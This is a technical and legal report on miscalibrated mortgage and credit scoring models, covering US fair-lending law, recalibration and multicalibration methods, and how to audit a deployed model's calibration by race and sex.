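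New Jersey has gone further. On December 15, 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's national trade group, sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the association's account of how the rule differs from federal law:

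- A challenger may use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
- The challenger does not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.
- In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Under HUD's 2023 rule, the challenger must prove that one did.

The association argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. It claims that federal law overrides the rule and that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled on the case as of Romero's September 4 report.

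If the rule survives, the third difference could matter most for scoring models. An applicant rarely has the data to build a better model, but a lender does. A lender that never looked for an alternative would have trouble proving that none existed.

### Whether a lender can defend a miscalibrated score

Suppose a mortgage score predicts a 5% default risk for a group of men and women, but 4% of the women and 6% of the men default. A woman who pays too much because of this error would struggle to show disparate treatment, since the lender treated her like a man with the same score.

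A woman who challenged the model as miscalibrated would have difficulty with the first step of a disparate-impact claim, showing a disparity. Men and women with the same score receive the same decisions and prices, so the usual comparison would show no gap. She would have to persuade the court to compare each group's treatment with its actual risk. No court has decided whether miscalibration alone can count as a disparate impact.

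If she got past that step, the lender would argue that the score measures creditworthiness. It could show that borrowers with higher predicted risks default more often and that the predictions are right on average. She could reply that an overall check is not enough, citing *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The Supreme Court there rejected a company's evidence for its employment tests, partly because the company had checked them only on experienced White workers but gave them to job applicants who were younger, less experienced and often not White. The 1976 Senate report on ECOA named *Albemarle* as a guide for credit cases. A default model tested mostly on White borrowers whom lenders had approved has a similar weakness.

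The overstatement also does little for the lender's business, because it leads the lender to reject profitable borrowers. But the lender could respond that it has a business need for a score that predicts default, and that this one is the best it can lawfully build without using applicants' sex. The woman would then have to identify an alternative the lender could legally use, such as additional repayment data. No court has decided whether a lender must show that its credit score is accurate for each protected group.

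The argument changes if the score understates a group's risk, as several studies found for Black borrowers. Lenders refuse Black applicants more often, so a plaintiff might well show a gap in approval rates at the first step. Evidence that the score understates their risk would then help the lender, because a more accurate score would probably lead it to refuse more Black applicants.

Even then, the plaintiff could win at the third step if rent records would let the lender approve more of the people who will repay, without increasing defaults. This is possible because a score can understate a group's average risk and still be too noisy to identify the group's safest applicants. Selective labels may also distort the lender's evidence.

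Civil rights law protects White borrowers and men as well as Black borrowers and women. If a score understates Black borrowers' risk and overstates everyone else's, a White applicant could argue that the error raised the price of their loan. No court has decided such a claim.

A lender might also discover an error and do nothing about it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a government intentionally discriminates against women only if it chose a policy at least partly because it would harm them, and that knowing about the harm is not enough. *Feeney* was a constitutional case about public jobs. Courts have not decided whether a lender that keeps using a score it knows is wrong "applies" a proxy with the intention of harming a group, in the sense of the 2026 commentary. The lender's knowledge would still make its conduct harder to defend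 in a disparate-impact case if a lawful fix was available.

### Why correcting a score by race or sex may be illegal

In the earlier example, applicants have identical files, but 4% of those in group A and 7% of those in group B would default. A blind model gives them all a risk of 5%, so a lender with a 6% cut-off approves them all. An aware model gives the correct risk for each group, so the lender refuses everyone in group B. If the groups are racial, a refused applicant can point to an approved applicant who has the same finances and differs only in race.

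The commentary on Regulation B restricts the variables a scoring system may use: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The CFPB kept that sentence in 2026. The ban applies even if the trait makes the score more accurate, so it covers models that use a prohibited trait as an input, like the one Coots and colleagues tested.

The Supreme Court rejected accuracy as a defense in an employment case, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department required women to pay more into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct, but the Court ruled that the law protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. Similarly, 93% of the applicants in group B would have repaid. *Manhart* did not involve credit, but its reasoning closely fits a score adjusted by race or sex.

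The same objection applies to a correction that helps a protected group. If a lender lowered women's predicted risk from 5% to 4% and raised men's to 6%, a man would pay more than a woman with an identical file because of his sex.

Lenders can use information about race or sex in other ways, and the law is less settled for some of them.

| What the lender does | Do identical files get the same score? | Legal position in early December 2026 |
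|---|---|---|
| Uses race or sex only to test the score | Yes | Regulation B allows qualifying self-tests, but the lender may not use the results to judge individual applicants by those traits |
| Includes race or sex as a variable | No | Regulation B prohibits it |
| Uses a separate calibration curve or cut-off for each race or sex | No | Very likely disparate treatment; no court has ruled on a lender that did this to improve accuracy |
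| Uses race or sex to train a model, but not to score applicants | Yes | No court has decided |
| Chooses between blind models partly by their effects on each group | Yes | No court has decided |
| Includes age as a variable | No | Allowed if the system meets the soundness standard and does not penalize applicants aged 62 or older |

Testing by race is less certain when a lender has to estimate race from names and addresses. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using these estimates to check their compliance. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Mortgage lenders depend less on estimates because they already collect applicants' race and sex for HMDA reporting.

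*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the closest precedent for the two blind methods in the table that no court has considered. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that compares several models before using any of them looks more like the employer designing a test, and takes less legal risk than one that replaces a working model solely to change its approval rates by race.

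Special purpose credit programs used to let for-profit lenders consider race openly in limited cases. A lender could reserve a program for a group whose members would probably not have received credit otherwise, or would have received it on worse terms. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the restrictions practically eliminate these programs for historically underserved groups. The ban does not cover nonprofit programs or programs authorized by federal or state law, though other laws may limit those. Even under the old rules, these programs could only widen access to credit for the groups they served. They did not allow a lender to raise a Black applicant's predicted risk because of race, though an accurate correction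 would often require that if the studies of Black borrowers are right.

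## Ways to correct miscalibration and their costs

A lender whose scores are miscalibrated can adjust them, move the cut-off or build a different model. The remedies that fix group errors most directly require each applicant's race or sex, which lenders generally may not use in scoring.

| Remedy | What changes | Protected trait used in training or fitting? | Used to score or decide on applicants? |
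|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating the whole model | All scores, by one formula | No | No |
| Recalibrating each group | Scores, by a separate formula for each group | Yes | Yes |
| Group-specific cut-offs | The risk at which the lender refuses | Yes | Yes |
| Multicalibration | Scores in particular groups and score ranges | If the groups are protected | If the groups are protected |
| Averaging out a trait | The training method | Yes | No |
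| Adding data | The facts the model uses | No | No |
| Searching for less discriminatory alternatives | The choice of model | To compare models | No |

Selective labels limit all of these. A correction fitted to people who received loans may be wrong for the people a lender refuses.

### Recalibrating the whole model

The simplest remedy is to keep the model and adjust its scores. The lender takes loans it did not use to train the model, compares each loan's score with its outcome, and fits a formula that converts old scores into new ones.

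The logistic method, also known as Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

log-odds of new score = *a* + *b* × log-odds of old score,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Changing *a* raises or lowers every score, and changing *b* spreads the scores apart or draws them together. In the first example in this report, Model B predicted risks of 2%, 6% and 16% for borrowers whose true risks were 1%, 3% and 8%. With *a* = −0.84 and *b* = 0.96, the formula turns those predictions into 1.0%, 3.0% and 8.1%.

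Isotonic regression replaces each score with the default rate observed at that score, adjusted where necessary so that a higher old score never becomes a lower new one. If four equal-sized bins have default rates of 3%, 6%, 5% and 12%, the middle two are out of order, so the method merges them at 5.5%. Because it doesn't assume a formula, it can fit any rising pattern, but it needs more data than the logistic method.

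Neither method reorders borrowers, although isotonic regression creates some ties. They therefore can't make a model better at telling safe borrowers from risky ones.

These conversions also can't correct groups separately, because two borrowers who had the same score before the conversion will have the same score after it. In the earlier two-group example, the scores were too high for group A and too low for group B but right on average, so recalibrating the whole model would change nothing. Raising the scores to reduce group B's error would increase group A's.

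Recalibration helps when a model is wrong in the same direction for everyone. The mortgage model that Elzayn and colleagues built understated risk in 2017 for both Black and White borrowers, but more for Black borrowers. Recalibrating it on 2017 loans would remove most of the error for White borrowers, who make up most of the data, and would reduce but not eliminate the error for Black borrowers.

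### Recalibrating each group separately

A lender that knows everyone's group can fit a separate conversion for each group. The table applies this to the two-group example, with the 6% cut-off and the $94,000 loss on default used earlier. The last column gives the charge at which the lender would break even by approving the applicant.

| Borrowers | Score before | Score after | Decision before and after | Break-even charge before and after |
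|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in group A | 5% | 4% | Approve, approve | $4,900, $3,900 |
| 600 in group A | 10% | 8% | Refuse, refuse | $10,400, $8,200 |
| 200 in group B | 5% | 9% | Approve, refuse | $4,900, $9,300 |
| 400 in group B | 10% | 13% | Refuse, refuse | $10,400, $14,000 |

The new scores match the default rates in both groups. The lender gains, because it no longer makes 200 loans with an expected loss of $3,000 each. Group A gains too if the lender prices by risk. Group B loses, because the lender now refuses 200 more of its members, 182 of whom would have repaid. Group A's approval rate stays at 57% while group B's falls from 33% to zero, so better calibration widens the approval gap from 24 percentage points to 57.

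If scores understate the mortgage risk of Black borrowers, as most of the studies found, correcting the error by race means refusing more Black applicants or charging them more. The correction has the opposite effect if scores overstate a group's risk, as they did for women in the personal-loan audit by Coots and colleagues.

Some of those applicants already have reason to complain. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that Bakker and colleagues compared 25-year-olds who had spotless repayment records both before and after they were scored. Black consumers' scores in this group were on average more than 30 points lower than White consumers'. A correction by race would lower these Black consumers' scores further, because it makes the same adjustment for everyone of the same race with the same score.

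Small groups also make the correction unreliable. With only 200 borrowers in a cell, chance typically moves an observed default rate of 9% by about two percentage points in either direction. The logistic method is more reliable than isotonic regression for small groups because it estimates only two numbers per group.

### Group-specific cut-offs

After correcting its scores, the lender could try to restore group B's approvals by raising the risk cut-off for everyone. The cut-off would have to be 9%, which would also admit the 600 people in group A with an 8% risk. The lender's expected profit of $1.6 million would become an expected loss of $200,000, and the approval gap would grow to 67 points.

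Separate cut-offs avoid this. If the lender accepts a 9% risk only in group B, it makes the same decisions as it did with the original score and expects to earn $1 million, but it now knows the risk it is taking. If the groups are racial, using separate cut-offs is very likely disparate treatment.

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested approval cut-offs that varied with neighborhood income. They built default models from Equifax credit records for 2000 to 2021 and simulated a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. With one cut-off for everyone, the lender approved 91% of applicants who would have repaid in higher-income neighborhoods and 85% in low- and moderate-income ones.

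Meursault and colleagues then lowered the cut-off in the poorer neighborhoods until the two rates were about equal. The share of people there who were approved and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who were approved and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. About five additional borrowers repaid for each additional one who defaulted. They estimated that the change cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit. That estimate is rough, because at a four-to-one ratio of loss per default to gain per repaid loan, five additional repaid loans for each additional default should have raised profit slightly.

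They also found that a lender that replaced logistic regression with boosted trees and lowered the cut-off at the same time earned more than before, and the gap in approvals among applicants who would repay disappeared. The applicants made worse off are those who receive loans and then default. It is unclear whether fair-lending law permits cut-offs based on neighborhood income, which is not a protected trait but is correlated with race.

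Correcting the scores before choosing cut-offs seems to help. In tests of methods that adjust decisions to meet a fairness target, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports fairer results with calibrated scores than uncalibrated ones. But this correction may not be essential, since *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) reports good results from a similar adjustment on census data, using an ordinary model with no guarantee of calibration by group.

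### Multicalibration

Recalibrating by race can leave errors by sex, and recalibrating by sex can leave errors by race. Multicalibration aims for calibration in many overlapping groups at once. In the definition that Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use, a score *f* meets the standard if, for every group *c* and every score range *w*,

|E[*c*(*X*) × *w*(*f*(*X*)) × (*Y* − *f*(*X*))]| ≤ ε.

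Here *X* is the applicant's file, and *Y* is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, *c* is 1 for members of the group, *w* is 1 for scores in the range, and each is 0 otherwise. The tolerance, ε, is the largest average error allowed.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published the original algorithm in 2018. For a default model, it works as follows:

1. Set aside loans with known outcomes, list the groups to protect, and divide the scores into ranges.
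2. For each group and score range, subtract the average score from the default rate.
3. Find the combination with the largest error. If that error is within the tolerance, stop.
4. Add the error to the score of everyone in that combination, and save the change as a rule.
5. Sort the new scores into ranges and go back to step 2.

The lender scores a new applicant by applying the saved rules one at a time, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. The lender must know the applicant's sex to apply a rule such as "subtract two points from women with scores between 4% and 6%".

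In the invented example below, four sets of 1,000 applicants start with a score of 5%. The algorithm first corrects the scores by sex, which puts women and men in different score ranges. It then detects that the men's new score is wrong for both group A and group B.

| Applicants | True risk | Original score | After rules for women and men | After rules for groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in group A | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
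| Men in group A | 5% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Women in group B | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Men in group B | 9% | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The first round made the score worse for men in group A, so the algorithm has to repeat its checks. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), the procedure can start from any model and only ever lowers the squared error, but it makes the model more complex.

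The choice of tolerance needs care because the definition averages over the whole population, which gives small groups little weight. In the earlier two-group example, the 200 people in group B with a 5% score had eight more defaults than predicted. Averaged over all 2,000 borrowers, that is an error of 0.004. The score would pass with a tolerance of 0.01, even though it understates these people's risk by four percentage points.

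Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, explain that a correction based on too few cases in a score range will not carry over to new people. For standard versions of the algorithm, the data needed to guarantee a given error grows with about the fourth power of 1/error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. More groups also require more computing. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that experiments with a leading version covered at most three attributes, which combined into about 14 to 28 groups.

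### Whether multicalibration beats ordinary training

Loans that a lender sets aside for correcting a model's calibration could have been used to train a better model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* by running multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, including HMDA data and credit-card defaults. They measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

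On the credit-card data, multicalibration reduced that error by at most one percentage point for models that were already well calibrated overall. On the HMDA data, it reduced the error by 3 to 7 percentage points. Setting aside 40% of the training data gave a neural network its best calibration, but setting aside only 10% gave its best accuracy, which was about two percentage points higher. Isotonic regression often did nearly as well as multicalibration and needed no tuning.

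Newer methods do better. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The method trains boosted trees on the borrower's details and the existing score, so it can find groups and score ranges with large errors without being given a list of groups. It then repeats this with the corrected score until predictions on separate data stop improving. The table shows how much four methods reduced a logistic regression's calibration error for the worst group, averaged across 11 datasets.

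| Method | Many automatically generated groups | A few chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Another method based on boosted trees | 12% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

Isotonic regression gave the best calibration for the whole population but improved it much less for individual groups, as expected, since the method uses only the score. MCGrad's advantage nearly disappeared on the credit-card data, where it reduced the error across the automatically generated groups by only 4%.

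These results provide less evidence about mortgage default than one might expect from the datasets. The HMDA task was to predict whether lenders accepted an application, not whether borrowers repaid. The credit-card data did cover default, but the protected attributes were sex, age, education and marital status, not race. Hansen and colleagues also defined most groups by features in the data, so a model trained on those features may learn the group differences without correction. A mortgage model that doesn't use race can't learn racial differences this way, and none of the multicalibration tests here used such a model with data on repayment and borrowers' race.

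### Training with a trait and averaging it out

A lender can include race when training the model, so that the estimated effects of other variables don't include the effect of race, and then remove race from the final score. To remove it, the lender uses the model to predict each applicant's risk once for every racial group, then averages those predictions using the same weights for all applicants. People whose files are identical apart from race therefore get the same score.

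The effect is clearest in the earlier example of red and blue borrowers, where a characteristic, *x*, was related to color but had no effect on default. Red borrowers make up 60% of the total, so the averaged score is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 6% = 4.2% for everyone.

| Borrowers | True risk | Blind model | Color averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 red, low or high *x* | 3% | 5.25% | 4.2% |
| 500 red, middle *x* | 3% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
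| 300 blue, low or high *x* | 6% | 5.25% | 4.2% |
| 100 blue, middle *x* | 6% | 3.5% | 4.2% |

Averaging stops the model from penalizing red borrowers who resemble blue ones, but it worsens calibration by color. The average error grows from 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points for red borrowers, whose risk the score overstates, and from 1.2 to 1.8 for blue borrowers, whose risk it understates.

Averaging therefore suits cases where the difference between groups comes from bias in the records. When Tenev added a known bias to past lending decisions, averaging removed more of it than a blind model did. Averaging could also help a model that predicts default if debt collectors reported one group's unpaid bills more often than another's. It discards useful information if the groups' risks really differ, and its legality is untested.

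Another approach penalizes the model during training for giving groups different scores. Merrill, Jones and colleagues tested it in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, using HMDA records joined to repayment data, mainly for loans made from 2010 to 2016. At the same accuracy, the penalty raised the ratio of Black to White approval rates by more than 13%, which would take a ratio of 0.70 to about 0.79. The findings are preliminary, the data contained no refused applicants, and FairPlay, an algorithmic fairness company, co-wrote the study.

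The penalty also conflicts with calibration when the groups' default rates differ. If 4% of one group and 8% of another default, a model that gives both groups the same distribution of scores must be miscalibrated for at least one of them.

### Adding data

New information can correct a group error without using a protected trait. Suppose the lender obtains rent records for the 1,000 people with a 5% score in the two-group example. In both groups, the default rate is 3% among people who always paid rent on time and 13% among those who missed payments. Group A has 720 people who always paid on time and 80 who missed payments, while group B has 80 who always paid on time and 120 who missed payments. The lender retrains its blind model with the rent records and keeps the 6% cut-off.

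| Score used | Group A approved | Group B approved | Defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 50 | $1.0 million |
| Recalibrated by group | 800 | 0 | 32 | $1.6 million |
| Rent records added | 720 | 80 | 24 | $2.4 million |

The model with rent records is calibrated for both groups without using group membership. It still approves fewer people from group B than the original score did, but it selects the ones most likely to repay. The 200 people with missed payments, 120 of them from group B, are worse off.

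A lender might prefer to count rent records only when they help an applicant. It would then leave the predicted default risk of those 200 people at 5%, although 13% of them default. Applicants without any rent record, such as those who live with relatives, would gain nothing from the change.

Rent records are unlikely to explain all of a group difference, since even income and wealth leave most of the racial gap in delinquency unexplained. The records may help most with young applicants who have short files. Bakker and colleagues cite the 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper as showing that such files do not distinguish minority borrowers who repay reliably from riskier ones. A lender can test whether rent or bank-account records separate the two groups among its own past loans before paying for the records on every application.

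### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

Models that predict default about equally well can still reject different applicants. A lender can therefore train many models without using race or sex, then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that predict well enough. It needs data on borrowers' race and sex only to compare the models.

Most searches for less discriminatory models vary the settings of one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing different types first, which takes less computing and expertise. The team, most of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, trained five types on 2021 HMDA data, with and without race. They simulated a lender that approves the safest-looking applications until it has lent $1 billion, and plotted the expected value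 of the loans against the share of Black applicants denied.

No model was best on both loan value and the denial rate for Black applicants. Without race as an input, a random forest produced the highest loan value but also a higher denial rate for Black applicants. Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each fact about an applicant as independent evidence, had the lowest denial rate, but that version used race, so a lender could not adopt it.

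Samad and colleagues' framework is useful for laying out the choice, but its results don't show which model lenders should use. They assume that every approved loan was repaid and that every denied applicant would have defaulted, so a model scores well by copying past decisions. They also use each model's accuracy as the probability of repayment, so the comparison can't detect miscalibration. A lender could keep the method and substitute its own repayment records.

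Samad and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Gillis and colleagues that treats the search as an optimization problem. It either finds the least discriminatory linear model that meets the lender's business requirements or shows that no linear model meets them. This could help a lender in New Jersey, where a contested state rule requires the business to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The proof would cover only linear models that use the facts the lender already has.

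The disparity measure used to compare models also matters. Suppose a group's true risk is 7%, and one model predicts 5% while another predicts 6.5%. With a 6% cut-off, only the first model approves the group, so a search for the smallest approval gap would favor the less accurate model. A lender can prevent this by rejecting any model that is worse calibrated for some group than its current one before comparing approval gaps. It should also test the chosen model on loans left out of the search, because if that model was the best of a hundred, part of its advantage will be due to chance.

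## How to audit a deployed scoring model

The arithmetic of a calibration audit is easy. Most mistakes come from counting the wrong loans or from reading too much into small numbers.

### Decide what to test

The auditor should fix the model version, the population, the outcome and the time window before looking at any results. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to keep adjusting them until a gap appears or disappears.

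The auditor should use the predictions the lender saved when it made each decision. Running the model again on a newer credit report would let it use late payments that happened after the decision. If the lender switched models during the period, the auditor should audit each version separately. The auditor should also keep refused and withdrawn applications in the file to use in the checks on approvals.

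The auditor should measure the same outcome that the model predicts. If the model predicts whether a loan will become 90 days past due within 24 months, an auditor working in early December 2026 can use only loans made by about the end of November 2024. A loan paid off in month 10 did not default. But if another company took over servicing in month 10 and the record stops there, the outcome is unknown, and the auditor should check whether such loans are more common in one group.

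New models go untested for a long time. Loans made since the wider release of VantageScore 4.0, for example, won't have two years of repayment history until late 2028. In the meantime, a lender can use archived credit data to score old applications with the new model, and can watch for early trouble, such as loans 60 days past due within the first year.

Next, the auditor adds each borrower's race, ethnicity and sex to the data, which mortgage lenders already collect for HMDA reporting. The auditor should decide how to classify couples before seeing the results. For example, a loan to a Black woman and a White man could count in either group, in both or in a separate category. Borrowers who reported no race should stay in the audit as a separate group.

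### Compare predicted and observed defaults

The basic measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the actual number of defaults in a group of loans divided by the expected number. The auditor calculates the expected number by adding up the predicted risks of all the loans in the group. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimated the group's risk, and a ratio below 1 means the model overestimated it.

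In the hypothetical audit below, a lender with a 6% cut-off made 16,000 loans to White borrowers and 2,000 to Black borrowers. Each cell shows observed defaults, expected defaults and their ratio.

| Predicted risk | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 110 / 108 (1.02) | 12 / 10.5 (1.14) |
| 2% to 4% | 153 / 150 (1.02) | 26 / 21 (1.24) |
| 4% to 6% | 97 / 94 (1.03) | 40 / 28.5 (1.40) |
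| All loans | 360 / 352 (1.02) | 78 / 60 (1.30) |

The White borrowers' ratios matter as much as the Black borrowers'. If both groups had a ratio of 1.30, the likely cause would be a weaker economy. Here the model is nearly right for White borrowers but understates risk for Black borrowers.

### How many loans an audit needs

The model predicted an average risk of 3% for the 2,000 Black borrowers, and 78 of them, or 3.9%, defaulted. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor calculates

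z = (observed − expected) / √Σ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each loan's predicted risk. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a chance error, here about 7.6 defaults, so z is 18/7.6, or about 2.4. By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

With half as many loans and the same default rate, there would be 39 defaults among 1,000 borrowers instead of the expected 30. Then z is only about 1.7, which is too low to be statistically significant. The model could be just as wrong as before, but the auditor has less evidence of it. If the true default rate were 3.9%, an audit of 1,000 loans would detect the error only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,000 loans. Detecting a smaller error that often, such as a true rate of 3.3%, would take about 26,000 loans.

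An auditor should therefore never report that a model is calibrated for a small group just because the test found no significant miscalibration. It is better to report a confidence interval. For the 1,000 loans, the ratio of actual to predicted defaults is 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.7, so the model could be slightly overstating the group's risk or badly understating it.

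Intersections of groups are even harder to audit. If 800 of the 2,000 loans went to Black women with the same average predicted risk, the predicted number of defaults would be 24. The auditor would need to see at least 34, over 40% more, for the difference to be statistically significant. The auditor also can't infer the error for Black women from separate results for Black borrowers and for women, because the errors for those two groups may run in opposite directions, as they did in the personal-loan audit by Coots and colleagues. Within each racial group, that platform earned less on loans to men than on loans to women.

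An auditor can assume that the errors for race and sex add together, estimate each from all the loans, and then check whether Black women's defaults differ from what the sum predicts. Another option is to combine several years of loans. Both methods give more precise estimates, but the first can hide an error specific to Black women and the second can hide a recent change.

Testing five groups in ten score bands produces 50 z values, and two or three of them will usually look significant by chance. The z formula also treats defaults as independent, although a factory closure can cause many at once. If a group's loans are concentrated in a few counties, the formula understates the uncertainty.

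### Calibration intercept, slope and average error

The ratio can miss errors that cancel out, so the auditor also fits the logistic formula that lenders use for recalibration. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the intercept, *a*, is 0 and the slope, *b*, is 1. Auditors often estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, so that it measures the overall error. For the Black borrowers in the example, this intercept is about 0.27, which raises a 3% prediction to 3.9%.

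The slope shows whether the error changes with risk. Suppose the model is right for borrowers with a predicted risk of 3% but has a slope of 0.8. Then 1.2% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 1% would default, and 7.9% of those with a predicted risk of 10% would. The observed-to-expected ratio could still be 1. In the example, the slope is about 1.2 because the error grows as risk rises. However, with only 78 defaults, the margin of error is about ±0.5.

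Many studies instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted and observed rates:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |observed rateₖ − predicted rateₖ|.

Here *n*ₖ is the number of loans in bin *k* and *N* is the total. With the three score bands as bins, the ECE is 0.9 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.05 for White borrowers.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.5 points for the 2,000 Black borrowers and 0.2 for the 16,000 White borrowers. Using ten bins instead of three would raise the figure for Black borrowers to nearly 1 point, though fewer bins can hide more of the model's real errors.

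*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) demonstrates this bias with a well-calibrated model of deaths after heart attacks. The model's average error, measured from a smooth curve rather than bins, appeared to be 1.3 percentage points in samples of 500 patients and 0.44 points in samples of 32,000. The paper's best correction estimates the true error that, with chance added, would produce the observed average. It reduced the two figures to 0.67 and 0.39, leaving much of the bias in the small samples.

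The bias can make a fair model look unfair. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a model that appeared worse calibrated for dark-skinned patients only because there were fewer of them. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) tests a binning method that keeps adding bins as long as the observed rates rise steadily with the predictions, and finds that it helps most in small samples. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) combines this method with a separate correction for bias.

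For a mortgage audit, the observed-to-expected ratio and a calibration plot for each group are more useful than the ECE because they show the direction of an error. An auditor who does report the ECE can check it by drawing many random samples of 2,000 White borrowers, calculating the ECE for each, and counting how often it is at least as large as the ECE for Black borrowers.

### Look closely at the cut-off

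An error matters most where it can change a decision. In the example, 600 Black borrowers had predicted risks between 4% and 6%, averaging 4.75%. Their actual default rate was 6.7%, which is above the lender's break-even point. If true risk in this band is 1.4 times the prediction, everyone in the band with a prediction above about 4.3% has a true risk over the 6% cut-off. The auditor can count these applicants to estimate how many decisions the error changed.

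When a model overstates a group's risk, its wrong decisions are refusals, and refused applicants have no repayment records to count. The auditor can estimate how they would have repaid by extending the pattern among approved applicants just below the cut-off, but should report that estimate alongside the bounds for refused applicants, which need fewer assumptions.

The results may also depend on where the lender put the cut-off. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, note that comparing approvals or error rates tests the model together with the lender's decision rule, so a model can seem more or less fair when only the rule has changed. They instead compare the sizes of the prediction errors between groups. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the group labels many times and count how often they get a difference at least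 as large. In HMDA data, they found significant differences for all four models they tested, though these models predicted denials rather than defaults.

### Test approvals and prices

The auditor should also compare approval rates for applicants from different groups with the same predicted risk, then review exceptions, such as applications referred to an underwriter. Suppose the software refers 500 applicants with the same predicted risk from each group, and the underwriter approves 150 from group A and 100 from group B. The difference arose after scoring, so recalibrating the model would not fix it.

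Auditors need to make a similar comparison of interest rates and fees, using loans with the same predicted risk made in the same week, because market rates change. If the lender's data allow, tests based on returns or on applicants near the cut-off can add evidence, but a test of returns does not detect wrongful refusals.

### Repeat the audit

A lender should repeat the comparison at least once a year, and whenever it changes the model, the cut-off or the kind of borrower it seeks. Regulation B requires revalidation only for some scoring systems, but any model can become less accurate over time.

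Keeping a running total of defaults helps with small groups. Suppose a lender makes 500 loans a quarter to one group, expects 15 defaults from them and sees 19. For one quarter, z is about 1, which is unremarkable. After four such quarters there are 76 defaults against an expected 60, and z is about 2.1. But each check of the total adds another chance of a false alarm, so the lender should set a stricter threshold than 1.96 before it starts.

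A lender can see a change in its applicants immediately, but it needs two years to count defaults. If the share of applicants with short credit files doubles in one group, the lender can check those files without waiting for defaults.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Some applicants don't report their race, and lenders generally may not ask for it on other kinds of loans. Auditors then often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out its version step by step. It looks up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names to find what share of people with that name belong to each group. It then updates those shares with census data on the neighborhood:

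P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / sum of the same product over all races.

According to the census surname list, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic White. Suppose another 22% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Suppose also that a neighborhood is home to 2 of every million White adults in the country, 15 of every million Black adults and 4 of every million others. Multiplying each group's share of Smiths by its neighborhood rate gives 1.46, 3.30 and 0.20. Dividing each product by their total gives the chances that a Smith who lives there is White (29%), Black (67%) or from another group (4%). About 10% of Americans have surnames that aren't on the list, and the CFPB's version of this method drops them.

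How an auditor uses these probabilities can change the audit's result. Suppose 8% of Black borrowers default and 3% of other borrowers do. One neighborhood has 1,000 borrowers, each with an 80% chance of being Black, and 7% of them default. Another has 1,000 borrowers, each with a 20% chance of being Black, and 4% of them default.

| Method | Black borrowers | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
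| Give each person the most likely race | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| Weight each person by the probabilities | 6.4% | 4.6% | 1.8 points |
| Fit a line to the probabilities | 8% | 3% | 5 points |

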